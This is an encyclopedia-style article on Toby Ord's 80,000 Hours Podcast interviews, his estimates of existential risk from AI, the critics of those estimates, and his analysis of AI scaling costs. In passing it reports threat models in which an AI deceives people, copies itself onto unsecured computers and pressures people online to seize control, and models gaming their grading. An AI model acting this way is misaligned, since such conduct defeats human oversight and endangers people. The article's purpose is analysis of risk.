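# Toby Ord's interviews on existential risk and AI on The 80,000 Hours Podcast

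## The podcast, Ord's five interviews and the growing place of AI

80,000 Hours, named for roughly the number of hours in a working life, is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Benjamin Todd and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded it, according to 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team*. Its podcast began in June 2017, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site. Rob Wiblin, who trained as an economist, started the show and still hosts it, lately with several colleagues. Episodes usually feature one guest discussing one large problem, and can run past three hours.

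The podcast had about 127,000 subscribers across Spotify, YouTube and Apple Podcasts by late 2025, according to 80,000 Hours. That is a modest audience, but some listeners act on what they hear. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, surveyed people in 2023 about what had drawn them into work on global catastrophic risks. Of the respondents who said 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced them, 45% cited the podcast as an important part of that influence.

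Toby Ord is a moral philosopher at Oxford and, according to his staff profile, *Dr Toby Ord*, a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. His early work on global poverty led him to found Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge money to highly effective charities. He also co-founded effective altruism, a movement that includes 80,000 Hours and uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. He later turned to threats to humanity's survival, the subject of his book *The Precipice* (2020).

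Ord was also a trustee of 80,000 Hours. Wiblin (2017) disclosed this on air in *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, adding that "any sycophancy here is entirely sincere". 80,000 Hours still called Ord a trustee in its notes to *Toby Ord on existential risks* (2020), a re-release of his second interview. He has since left the post, and he was not on either of the two new boards that 80,000 Hours (2025) named when it separated from Effective Ventures, the charity that had housed it.

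The terms "existential catastrophe" and "existential risk" recur in all the interviews. An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise, and existential risk is the risk of such an event. The outcomes other than extinction matter a good deal for AI. In 2023, Wiblin described the figure in *The Precipice* as a one-in-ten chance that AI drives humanity extinct, and Ord corrected him, according to the 80,000 Hours transcript. The figure covers every existential catastrophe from AI, including futures in which people live on as servants of systems that do not value them. Ord thinks either outcome would lose 99% or more of what the future could have held, so he sees little need to distinguish between them.

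Unaligned AI pursues goals that conflict with what people want. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence far exceeds human ability. Transformative AI is a looser term. Ord uses it for AI that could take over the world if that were its goal, and that at least doubles the pace of science and technology.

Ord has appeared on the show five times, and AI took up more of the conversation as the years went by.

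| Interview | Date | Host | Subject | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 6 | 6 September 2017 | Rob Wiblin | Why the long-term future matters more than anything else | One item in a list of new dangers |
| No. 72 | 7 March 2020 | Rob Wiblin and Arden Koehler | *The Precipice* | One chapter of about ten minutes, out of more than three hours |
| No. 163 | Recorded June 2023 | Rob Wiblin | The perils of maximising the good one does | A closing part, which starts after two and a quarter hours |
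| No. 219 | June 2025 | Rob Wiblin | What AI companies get for ever more computing power | The main subject |
| Fifth interview | 6 August 2026 | Rob Wiblin | AGI timelines and AI that improves itself | The main subject |

The 2023 interview is the least like the others. It was prompted by the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who had said he wanted to earn a fortune to give it away. Ord spent most of the interview explaining why it is a mistake to pursue any single goal at the expense of everything else. The titles of the last two interviews, *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand* in 2025 and *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* from Wiblin (2026), suggest that his interests had shifted toward AI by then.

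### The 2017 argument

Ord's argument to Wiblin in 2017 was about the future in general. He described human history as a series of jumps in power, from farming and writing through the Scientific Revolution to the Industrial Revolution. The latest jump came about seventy years earlier, when nuclear weapons first gave people the means to destroy humanity. He said more such means were coming, and first mentioned AI here, in a list with synthetic biology and "maybe nanotechnology". Ord argued that wisdom and coordination had grown much more slowly than power, and that humanity can expect to survive only so many centuries like this one.

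Ord argues that the end of humanity would be far worse than other disasters mainly because it would cut off such a large future. Civilisation is about 10,000 years old and the species about 200,000, while the Earth should stay habitable for another 500 million years or more. If humanity lasts for even a small part of that time, nearly all the people who will ever live are still to come.

He then gave other reasons, so that the case would not depend on adding up welfare. Most of the great works of art and science may lie ahead. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century political thinker, described society as a partnership across generations, and a generation that wrecked this common project would be the worst that had ever lived. Ord also asked what virtues a whole civilisation might have, and thought ours lacked prudence. He said that gambling a billion years of civilisation for the sake of one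 century is like a person risking their entire life over what happens in this minute. (The proportion is roughly right: a ten-millionth of an eighty-year life is about four minutes.) Finally, humans may be the only beings who can understand the universe.

Wiblin added a reason for people who care only about those alive today to worry about the world ending. If everyone learned that the world would end in 2040, much of what people do now, from research to raising children, would lose its point.

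This breadth makes the argument hard to dismiss as a quirk of utilitarianism, the view that only total well-being counts. But only the appeal to future welfare yields enormous stakes, and it is also the most exposed to the objections that the two men went on to discuss, such as that benefits to future generations count for less, or that nobody can do much for those generations beyond improving the present. The appeals to partnership and virtue avoid some of these objections, but they give no obvious way to judge how much more a safer future matters than, say, curing malaria.

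The argument also doesn't rank the dangers. It implies that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and unaligned AI each matter in proportion to their chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Putting AI first requires the further premise that AI is the most likely of them to cause one.

### Did Ord put AI first?

Ord supplied that premise in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020), by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, where he put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. He put the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten, which he got by multiplying the chance of building something more intelligent than humanity by the chance of then losing control of the future. His estimate for engineered pandemics was one in thirty. A listener who accepted these figures and the 2017 argument had a complete case for working on AI before anything else.

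80,000 Hours relied on Ord to make its case to newcomers. Wiblin opened the 2020 episode by saying that he would probably not be doing his present job without Ord, who had recruited MacAskill and, with him, got effective altruism going. He said *The Precipice* was now the first book he would give to anyone who wanted an explanation of what he did and what 80,000 Hours recommended. The organisation later included it in a free book offer with three titles, and Wiblin named it first when he told listeners about the offer in his introduction to a later interview with MacAskill.

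On 6 October 2021, the date on its *Launching 'Effective Altruism* (2021), 80,000 Hours started a separate podcast feed for beginners called *Effective Altruism: Ten Global Problems*. The 2020 interview with Ord was the first episode, and 80,000 Hours recommended it there as "a perfect introduction to the problem of existential risks".

All this is good evidence that Ord shaped how the podcast introduced existential risk, but weaker evidence that he shaped how it introduced AI. Wiblin's tribute concerns his own career and the origins of a movement that also works on poverty and animal welfare. The beginners' series went on to cover global poverty, factory farming, criminal justice and journalism. Its episode on AI, the fourth in the list from 80,000 Hours, had a different guest, the writer Brian Christian.

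The chapter lengths of the 2020 interview also suggest that its planners didn't mean it chiefly as an argument about AI. The chapter on AI lasts ten minutes and twenty-two seconds, about a twentieth of the whole. Climate change got nearly twenty minutes and nuclear war twelve. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and threats from space got almost twenty minutes, although Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at roughly one in 10,000 per century.

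The dates are the strongest evidence that Ord's estimate did not make AI the top priority. According to *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its most pressing problem since 2016, a year before its podcast began and four years before Ord's estimate appeared in *The Precipice* (2020). The podcast's first guest, in June 2017, was Miles Brundage, who spoke about AI strategy and policy, and its third was Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI. When Wiblin published the first Ord interview that September, the reading list published with it already included the organisation's profile on "positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence" and a guide to careers in AI policy.

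Ord might still have influenced it personally. He was a trustee by 2017, and he and the organisation come from the same small circle in Oxford. MacAskill, whom he recruited, co-founded 80,000 Hours. Its present chief executive, Niel Bowerman, was once assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Ord worked on existential risk. Michelle Hutchinson, who took over the podcast's strategy in 2025, used to run Giving What We Can. People in a group like this exchange ideas for years, and those who agree may all have learned from the same third person, possibly Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose work on existential risk is also on the 2017 reading list.

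Ord gave the podcast a memorable number and its standard introduction to existential risk, and both probably helped to persuade listeners that AI was the top priority. The interviews cannot show whether he also persuaded 80,000 Hours, because he and his interviewers already agreed. Answering that would require an account of how the organisation drew up its ranking in 2016 and who argued for what.

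### The turn to AGI

For years AI was not the podcast's main subject, despite its top ranking. Even in early 2025, 80,000 Hours contrasted its career advisers, who already favoured people interested in AI risk, with the podcast, which "has been covering a variety of topics". An organisation-wide decision changed the show. Bowerman (2025) announced it on 20 March 2025 in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*.

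Bowerman's post gave three main reasons. AGI might plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. There was still time to influence it before laws and norms became fixed. And 80,000 Hours could help more people use that time. The organisation would keep its old material online but set a far higher bar for anything new that did not help the arrival of AGI go well. It called this a bet that might not pay off. In early 2026 it softened the first premise, changing "by 2030" to "within the next decade" and explaining that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

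The announcement does not mention Ord, and its reasoning does not depend on his work. The new element in 2025 was the belief that the danger was close. Ord's one-in-ten estimate covers a whole century and would be just as alarming if AGI were sixty years away. It had been in print for five years by then, and the podcast had not become a show about AI.

Progress in language models, the systems behind chatbots, had been pushing the show toward AI for some time. In June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Wiblin told Ord that AI had "gone a little bit crazy this year" and that the podcast had run many episodes on it. Ord said that just keeping up with AI now took a large fraction of his time. He was also struck by how fast respectable opinion had moved. The heads of three leading AI companies had just signed a statement that AI posed a risk of human extinction, and he thought that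 until very recently world leaders could not have voiced such a worry, even if they held it. In 2025, he told 80,000 Hours that AI was the area that had changed most since *The Precipice*.

The timing therefore suggests that improvements in AI, rather than Ord, caused the later shift. But while many people who watched the same models improve drew conclusions about office software or school essays, 80,000 Hours drew conclusions about the fate of humanity because it already held a view of the future much like the one Ord had set out in 2017. His framing may explain what kind of AI podcast the show became, though not the timing of the change.

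In late 2025 the podcast team expected around 80% of episodes to focus on AI for the foreseeable future. 80,000 Hours advertised for staff to turn the show into "a more comprehensive media platform covering AGI developments, risks, and governance". According to 80,000 Hours' *Open positions to grow our podcast team* (2025), listenership that year was about 60% higher than the year before, and employees of governments and leading AI companies regularly wrote in to say they found the episodes useful. By August 2026, when Rodriguez and Cox (2026) posted an interview about a proposed slowdown in AI development, the stated aim was to "help the world safely navigate the transition to transformative AI". 80,000 Hours now promises listeners the most important conversations about artificial intelligence on the show's home page, although the description further down still refers to the world's most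 pressing problems in general.

Some longtime listeners disliked the result. One commented on the team's late-2025 update that he had recommended the podcast to dozens of people, but to nobody since it switched to AI. Another found much of the non-technical material on AI repetitive. Someone replying for the podcast conceded that the show might have become too narrow and promised to take the complaints into account when planning the next year.

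A third commenter wanted more guests who would disagree with the hosts about how soon AGI might come, and cited Ord as an example. This listener wrote that Ord was as central to effective altruism as anyone, but had cast doubt in the 2025 interview on trends that many in the movement took for granted. Wiblin seems to have valued him for the same reason. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), Wiblin explained why many forecasters had come to expect AGI later than they did at the start of 2025. He relied on Ord for the technical core of the explanation, calling his work "the best public analysis of this that I’m aware of".

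## The one-in-ten estimate and the people who dispute it

Ord published his estimates as a table in *The Precipice*, and Wiblin read most of it aloud in the 2020 interview. Each figure is the chance that a particular danger causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's 2020 estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
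| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

AI makes up more than half of the total. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had tried to keep these numbers separate from the scientific ones in the book, such as astronomers' odds of a large asteroid strike. The numbers in the table are his own judgements, and he did not think the book's evidence would compel readers to share them. But he felt it would be almost irresponsible to write a book about these dangers and call them only "serious" or "severe", since people also use those words for one-in-a-million risks.

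He meant the figures to show the right order of magnitude, and he warns in a note to the table that each could easily be three times higher or lower. If the risk from AI were three times lower, it would be one in thirty, the same as his figure for engineered pandemics. So the table gives strong support for ranking AI far above nuclear war, but much weaker support for ranking it above pandemics.

Ord put the total risk at one in six on the assumption that people will do something about the dangers. If humanity carried on mostly ignoring them, he guessed the risk would be about one in three. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which we will probably remove. He expected near misses with AI and biotechnology to alert people to the dangers as the technologies matured.

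### Half times a fifth

Ord got the AI figure by multiplying two probabilities, a 50% chance that someone builds AI more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future.

For the first factor, he relied on his own knowledge of the field (his first degree was in computer science) and on surveys in which both AI experts and the public gave around 50%. He thought anyone with a wildly different number needed to explain why. The surveys are less reliable than this suggests. In the one he cites in *The Precipice*, researchers gave on average a 50% chance that by 2061 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Ord notes in a footnote that some respondents were asked about occupations instead of tasks, and their date was 2138.

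Ord explained the second factor by comparing humans with other species. Humans, rather than blackbirds or orangutans, control the future of life on Earth because of our intelligence and our ability to communicate and work together. A system that surpassed us in these abilities could take control from us, even without robots. Ord pointed out that Hitler and Stalin each began as one person and came to command a large share of the world's military power, mostly by getting other people to act for them. An AI could copy itself onto unsecured computers and pay, threaten or entice people online. It might not aim to kill everyone, since humans could be the most interesting thing within its reach.

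That explains how control could be lost, but not how likely that is. Ord based the 20% mainly on the views of people trying to align AI with human values, who were finding the work extremely difficult and were not very hopeful. This is weaker support than he had for the first factor, because people who choose to work on a problem tend to be the ones who think it is serious.

Raising the first factor from 50% to 90% brings the estimate to 18%, while cutting only the second to 4% brings it to 2%. Ord said in the interview that 2% was not all that different from his own figure, that it would take little evidence to move him that far, and that people should act in much the same way in either case. That last point is right for someone deciding whether AI risk deserves attention at all, but less so for someone choosing between AI and biosecurity, because at 2% AI ranks below engineered pandemics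 in Ord's own table.

Arden Koehler, the co-host, thought the 20% was a stronger claim than it looked, because it means that people will bring about something nearly all of them would hate. Ord agreed that one would hope nobody would switch the system on if the danger were obvious enough, but he gave two reasons for doubting that this would save us. First, states built nuclear weapons knowing that they could lead to mutual destruction, and some strategists counted that as an advantage. Second, the arguments about AI will probably stay uncertain, so some developers will put the risk at 50% and others at 2%, and those with the low estimates will be the ones who go ahead.

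### Where to start without evidence

Much of the disagreement is about what statisticians call a prior, which is what one should believe before seeing the evidence. Koehler asked why Ord did not start with a low probability of disaster and raise it only as far as strong evidence required. Ord replied that this sceptical stance has a social use in science, where it guards against false positives, but that a rational person should take "a realistic stance on everything". If typical AI researchers think there is an even chance of building something that displaces humans from their dominant position, he saw no reason to start out nearly certain that humans will stay in control.

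He also explained why uncertainty tends to push his numbers up. He doesn't know the true risk, so he spreads his belief over a wide range and takes the average. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20% ends up with an average of about 10%, even though one of those two possibilities is close to zero. For the same reason, he said, new evidence could change estimates of the big, uncertain risks the most.

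Koehler objected that this would leave us with far too much to worry about, since we are most uncertain about dangers nobody has thought of. Wiblin agreed that at some level the argument proves too much. Ord largely accepted this. He said he would be a lot less concerned about AI without two specific arguments: the analogy with humanity's rise, and the argument that a system bent on maximising any goal would have reason to deceive people and take control from them. He granted that the objection might still have some force.

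This reply makes his position easier to defend, but it also means that uncertainty alone cannot justify the estimate. The two arguments have to be good, and both are about agents, systems that choose actions to bring about results. Ord accepted that he would be much less worried if advanced AI turned out to be a very intelligent system that only answered questions, and nobody could or would turn it into an agent. He added that confining a system to giving answers would not be enough, because most of the trouble would remain if it picked its answers for their effects, such as earning a high rating.

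### The case for a lower figure

Six weeks before Ord's interview, MacAskill told the podcast that he now put existential risk this century at about 1%, down from 20%. The figure covers every danger, so his estimate for AI must have been lower. In *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (2020), by Wiblin and Harris, he explained that he had arrived at the 20% by adopting the views of people he respected, Ord in particular, before he began a book on the subject and tried to work out what he thought himself.

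He had several reasons for a starting range of 0.1% to 1%. The risk over recent decades had probably been no higher than 0.1%. Americans alone should be willing to pay trillions of dollars, just to protect their own lives, to reduce extinction risk by one percentage point, so a high risk would mean that governments are astonishingly irrational. People are usually too cautious about new technologies, which rarely kill large numbers of people. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 95% of humanity by 2100 at only about 0.5%. Wiblin found all this plausible for risks other than AI, but thought AI alone posed more than a 1% risk.

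In March, Ord answered the point about governments. Britain has about 1% of the world's people, so a British government that counts only its own citizens will see 1% of the benefit of making the world safer, and it will also ignore future generations. Countries had spent decades arguing over who should cut carbon emissions first, even though the science is fairly clear. He doubted that politics would do better with difficult arguments about the goals artificial agents tend to have.

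MacAskill also made a more abstract argument about whether we live at the "hinge of history", the most influential time there will ever be. He reasoned that if humanity might last a million centuries, the chance that this one matters most should start at around one in a million, and our evidence may be too fuzzy to raise it very far. Ord thought this spread the probability too evenly. Extinction can happen only once, and an early extinction rules out all later ones, so the chance of being the decisive century should fall over time. He also thought the argument proved too much, because a one-in-a-million starting point would make extinction this century almost impossible before anyone had looked at a single danger.

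His alternative was a version of Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from how long the world has gone without it. The rule assumes that the event has a fixed but unknown chance of happening in each period, with every value equally likely at the outset. After *n* periods without the event, the probability that it happens in the next *m* periods is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Ord counted in human lives instead of centuries. About 5% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so setting *n* to 95 and *m* to 5 gives roughly one in twenty. Even someone who gave Ord's model only a 10% chance of being right would still get about one in 200, thousands of times higher than one in a million.

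The same formula implies that the decisive moment almost certainly came long ago. Ord did not believe this, and he called this implication the best objection to his approach. He could repair the model by adding that early humans had little power over the future, but he worried that this would amount to rigging it. The exchange seriously weakens the case for the one-in-a-million prior, but it doesn't support one in ten as the risk from AI, because a century can be decisive in other ways.

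Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, criticised the arguments themselves in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020), by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris. The classic case, made by Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, often involves a "brain in a box", a single system that leaps from modest to overwhelming abilities while the rest of the world changes little. Garfinkel thought that AI would more likely improve smoothly, with many systems in use along the way, so people would see failures in weaker systems and have time to correct them. He also doubted that developers would create a highly intelligent system before finding out its goals, since training shapes its abilities and goals together. MacAskill similarly complained that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had only four pages on deep learning, the method that later dominated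 the field.

Another criticism splits Ord's second factor into three steps. A superhuman AI must gain the means to overpower humanity, have a reason to do it, and keep control permanently. None of these follows from intelligence alone. Hitler and Stalin were not the greatest minds of their time, and they took over institutions that already existed. Many intelligent creatures, including humans, settle for good enough rather than maximising anything. An AI's aims might also change after it took power. If each step has a one-in-ten chance, the total risk is 50% × 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.05%, which is 1/200 of Ord's figure.

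The problem with this calculation is in its last steps. Even if persuasion or political skill matters more than intelligence, AI may come to exceed people in those too. A system hostile enough to seize power and strong enough to succeed would very probably keep it, so the final step should be close to 100% rather than 10%. That change alone raises the total to about 0.5%. The rest of the gap depends on how likely AI systems are to seek power and be able to take it, and the critics and Ord have different hunches about that.

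MacAskill has since moved a long way towards Ord. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the prospect of human-level AI within three to five years. He had been informally comparing predictions that assume broad historical trends will continue, as his hinge of history argument did, with predictions based on the details of how a particular change works. He found that the second kind had done better on the early spread of COVID-19, vaccines, solar power and AI. He acknowledged that "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, did not share his new views.

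### What the forecasters expected

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was the best attempt to settle such disputes by getting the two camps to talk. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, explained them and tried to change each other's minds, with rewards for good arguments as well as accuracy. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Both are well below Ord's figure, but his estimate covered more than extinction.

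Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views during the months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, more so on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

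By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

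The results don't establish that the superforecasters were also wrong about the danger. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between a person's short-run accuracy and their view of long-run risk. The results count against low estimates that depend on AI progressing slowly, but they provide little evidence about whether people would lose control of the AI once they had it.

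The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further, arguing in 2024 that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy at all. A trustworthy forecast needs a record of similar events or a well-tested theory of how the event happens. Astronomers have both for asteroid impacts. No such record or theory exists for humans losing control to AI, so a figure like Ord's is a personal judgement, even though it looks like a measurement.

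Ord would agree with much of this, since he presented his table as personal judgement. He argued in 2020 that an existential catastrophe can never have a precedent, because nobody could learn from the first one, and that humanity therefore has to get better at reasoning about things "before something’s happened 1000 times". That seems to justify taking precautions under uncertainty, but not letting a budget depend on the difference between 3% and 10%.

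### The case for a higher figure

Other critics think Ord is far too optimistic. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if AI companies build AI smarter than humans at everything, life on Earth will end. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, takes this to be a claim about the companies' current plans rather than a remote hypothetical. In Ord's terms, the second factor is then close to 100%, so the total risk is about as high as the chance that someone builds such a system.

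In 2020 Ord said that if we don't know what advanced AI will look like, we can't put the risk from it at 90% either. To justify near certainty, Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need an argument that covers almost every way of building superhuman AI, including ways nobody has tried.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is less certain of disaster but still puts the risk above Ord's figure. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover. By November 2026 he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's report of his remarks at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

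### Ord's second thoughts

Ord returned to his estimates in February 2024 in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk to an effective altruism conference. He said the best news about AI was the change in the kind of system at the frontier. When he wrote *The Precipice*, the leading systems were game-playing agents that had learned to outmanoeuvre any opponent but had no information about human values. Language models are not inherently agents, so the threat he had concentrated on in the book no longer directly applied. They are also trained on a vast amount of human writing, much of it about how people treat each other and what others think of that treatment. In Ord's view, the problem had changed from telling AI what people value to making it care about those values.

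But he also thought the AI race had become fiercer. Microsoft had used its stake in OpenAI to challenge Google in search, with a chatbot that threatened some of its users, and Google had merged its two AI laboratories in response. Ord feared that such large companies would push laboratories into riskier releases and make it harder to stop in an emergency. Meanwhile, governments had begun to take the danger seriously, and 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration at Britain's AI summit in 2023. He concluded that there was "no clear direction for the overall risk" from AI.

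Ord pointed out that even a doubling of the risk might not have changed the figure, because he had usually rounded his estimates to the nearest factor of ten. He had also expected people to respond to the dangers, so his original estimate already included part of the good news about governments. COVID-19 gave him some reason to doubt that assumption. He had expected a clear danger to unite people, but the unity lasted a few months, and spending on defences against future pandemics was disappointing.

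In 2025, Wiblin asked Ord whether the one-in-ten estimate had gone up or down. "I'm not sure," Ord said. He called it a gift that the easiest way to build general AI had turned out to be training on human text, which produced systems that were not agents by default. Nobody had chosen that method for its safety, and he thought this kind of luck had helped us more than any deliberate effort. He also thought the companies racing to build AI had shown that they would cut corners to win.

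This good luck may not last, because AI companies now put much more effort into reinforcement learning and agents. The first of Ord's two factors, the chance of superhuman AI by 2120, has clearly risen from 50%, since by 2026 his median date for transformative AI was 2038. If that chance is now 90%, keeping the total at one in ten means cutting the chance of losing control from 20% to about 11%. Whether the good luck justifies that cut depends on whether a model that can identify what people consider right will also act on it, which Ord and Wiblin left open in 2025.

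## What AI scaling buys and what it costs

Ord's 2025 interview was about what AI companies get for the money they spend on compute, the processing used to train or run a model. Until about 2024, most of the extra compute went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Ord compared this to paying for an employee's education, from high school through graduate school. Inference scaling, which means using more compute each time someone uses the model, is like giving the employee longer to do the job. A model that answers immediately is like someone who has to write a client's report in one go. With ten or a hundred times the compute, it can draft, criticise and revise, and the user sees only the final version.

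Ord told 80,000 Hours that companies turned to other kinds of scaling because pre-training had started to disappoint. OpenAI put about ten times as much compute into GPT-4.5 as into GPT-4, then launched it with little publicity and soon announced its retirement. High-quality text may have been running out. Wiblin thought that people who had predicted that progress would stall were probably right about pre-training and wrong about AI overall, since the companies found other things to scale. Ord agreed that they had, but saw no reason to expect the new kinds of scaling to work as well as scaling pre-training had.

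### The scaling paradox

Ord also thought the old kind of scaling was less efficient than its reputation suggested. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), a paper from OpenAI, showed that loss falls smoothly as compute rises. This helped convince Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, both then at OpenAI, that bigger models were the way forward. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Ord pointed out how slow that fall is. On OpenAI's graph, cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times as much compute.

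Loss is proportional to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is compute. Since 0.05 is one twentieth, halving the loss requires doubling the compute twenty times, which multiplies it by 2^20, or just over a million. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each of those steps should have cut the loss by only about a fifth, since 70^−0.05 is about 0.81.

Yet Ord accepts that anyone who used the models could tell that each was far better than the last. He told Wiblin that the error score may be a bad measure of what matters, and that every halving of it had brought "tremendous improvements". The pioneers of scaling had also noticed, as academics had not, that companies could afford some experiments that were too expensive for any university.

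Part of the paradox arises because loss is a logarithm. A drop from 6 to 3 means that the probability a model typically gives to the correct next word rises from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 20. Text is also partly unpredictable, so no model could reduce the loss to zero. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the floor at 1.69. Ord points out that their curve bends the wrong way, with each cut in loss taking more compute than the 2020 formula implies, but any curve approaching a floor has to bend this way. By their formula, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks roughly as *C*^−0.15, so halving it takes about ninety times the compute. Ord's figure of a million is correct for total loss, but it makes scaling look much worse at removing avoidable errors than it is.

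### The $10,000 hour

A company pays for pre-training once and for inference every time someone uses the model. Ord's rule of thumb was that using more inference to match the benefit of a tenfold increase in pre-training makes each use ten times as expensive. Suppose that AI needs two more hundredfold steps beyond GPT-4 to transform the economy. If both have to come from inference, each use costs 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as much, so a system that would have cost $1 an hour costs $10,000 an hour. Companies would rush to hand work over to the system at the lower price, but not much might change at first at the higher one.

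In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord cites estimates that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes 1,000 times the inference compute, rather than 100. The two figures are compatible because a model trained with 100 times the compute would be roughly ten times larger, and so would need ten times as much compute to run anyway.

Wiblin replied that prices were falling by almost a factor of ten each year, so $10,000 an hour might become $10 in three years. Ord agreed that they would fall, but complained that people treat these reductions as "manna from heaven". He said prices would stop falling at some point, and AI could still be too expensive for nearly all tasks when they did. Wiblin thought prices could still fall a lot, given how little energy a human brain uses. Ord suspected that getting anywhere near the brain's efficiency would take a different kind of system.

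If Ord was right about costs, powerful AI would arrive gradually, with new customers joining each time the price halved. The world might also get a preview, such as a six-hour demonstration of superhuman AI at the UN General Assembly. At $1 million an hour, this would cost $6 million, which he thought could be money well spent. Wiblin added that an early system with hostile aims would lack the compute to run enough copies of itself to rebel.

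Ord was less happy about what this meant for access. For a while anyone, rich or poor, could use the best AI in the world for $20 a month. He thought this had ended, since OpenAI had introduced a tier at ten times the price. He worried most that a company or government might secretly run its own model with a million times the usual compute, while most rules applied only to released models.

Cheap access has held up better than Ord expected. OpenAI launched its personal agents for higher-paying subscribers in September 2026 and opened them to $20 subscribers on 2 December, according to Fortune, so richer customers had a head start of about three months. But we can't tell from the price how much computing each subscriber gets, or what the companies run for themselves.

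Inference scaling also changes the value of a trained model's weights, the numbers that define it. If most of the compute goes into using a model, someone who downloads or steals the weights still has to pay for most of the compute that makes it capable. Ord thought this made both open releases and theft matter less, although a group with a lot of compute might turn an ordinary open model into a formidable one.

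Inference scaling weakens rules based on training compute, which apply to any model trained with more than a set amount. A model below the threshold could become dangerous if someone ran it with a million times the normal inference. That user would need only as much compute as a million ordinary users, which is hard to spot in a company's total. Ord doubted that anyone could fix these thresholds, but still saw promise in tracking who owns and rents the chips. He had written the essay behind these ideas in a week, and told Wiblin he wouldn't want people to change their plans based on it.

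### The o3 chart

In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, with results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people. A chart showed it scoring far above o1, which OpenAI had previewed three months earlier. Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), also published by Forethought, criticizes the chart. Its horizontal axis shows the cost per puzzle on a logarithmic scale, so each mark stands for ten times as much money as the one before. This flatters the results by making exploding costs look steady, whereas charts of Moore's law, the repeated doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes explosive growth look merely steady. The best o3 result used over 1,000 times the compute of the cheapest o1 result, and the chart never compares the two models at the same cost.

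Ord said that for each puzzle, the preview made 1,024 attempts, wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and picked its most common answer. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that ran the test, gives matching figures, with 5.7 billion tokens, or fragments of words, for 100 puzzles. Ord's price of "tens of thousands of dollars" per puzzle now looks too high. He gave it after noticing that ARC Prize had raised its estimates tenfold (Ord, 2025). ARC Prize has since revised the figure to $4,560, compared with the roughly $5 a puzzle it paid people.

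The preview scored 87.5% with those 1,024 attempts, but it had already scored 75.7% with just six, at $26 a puzzle. The extra attempts added only about twelve points and produced the enormous bill that made the result notorious.

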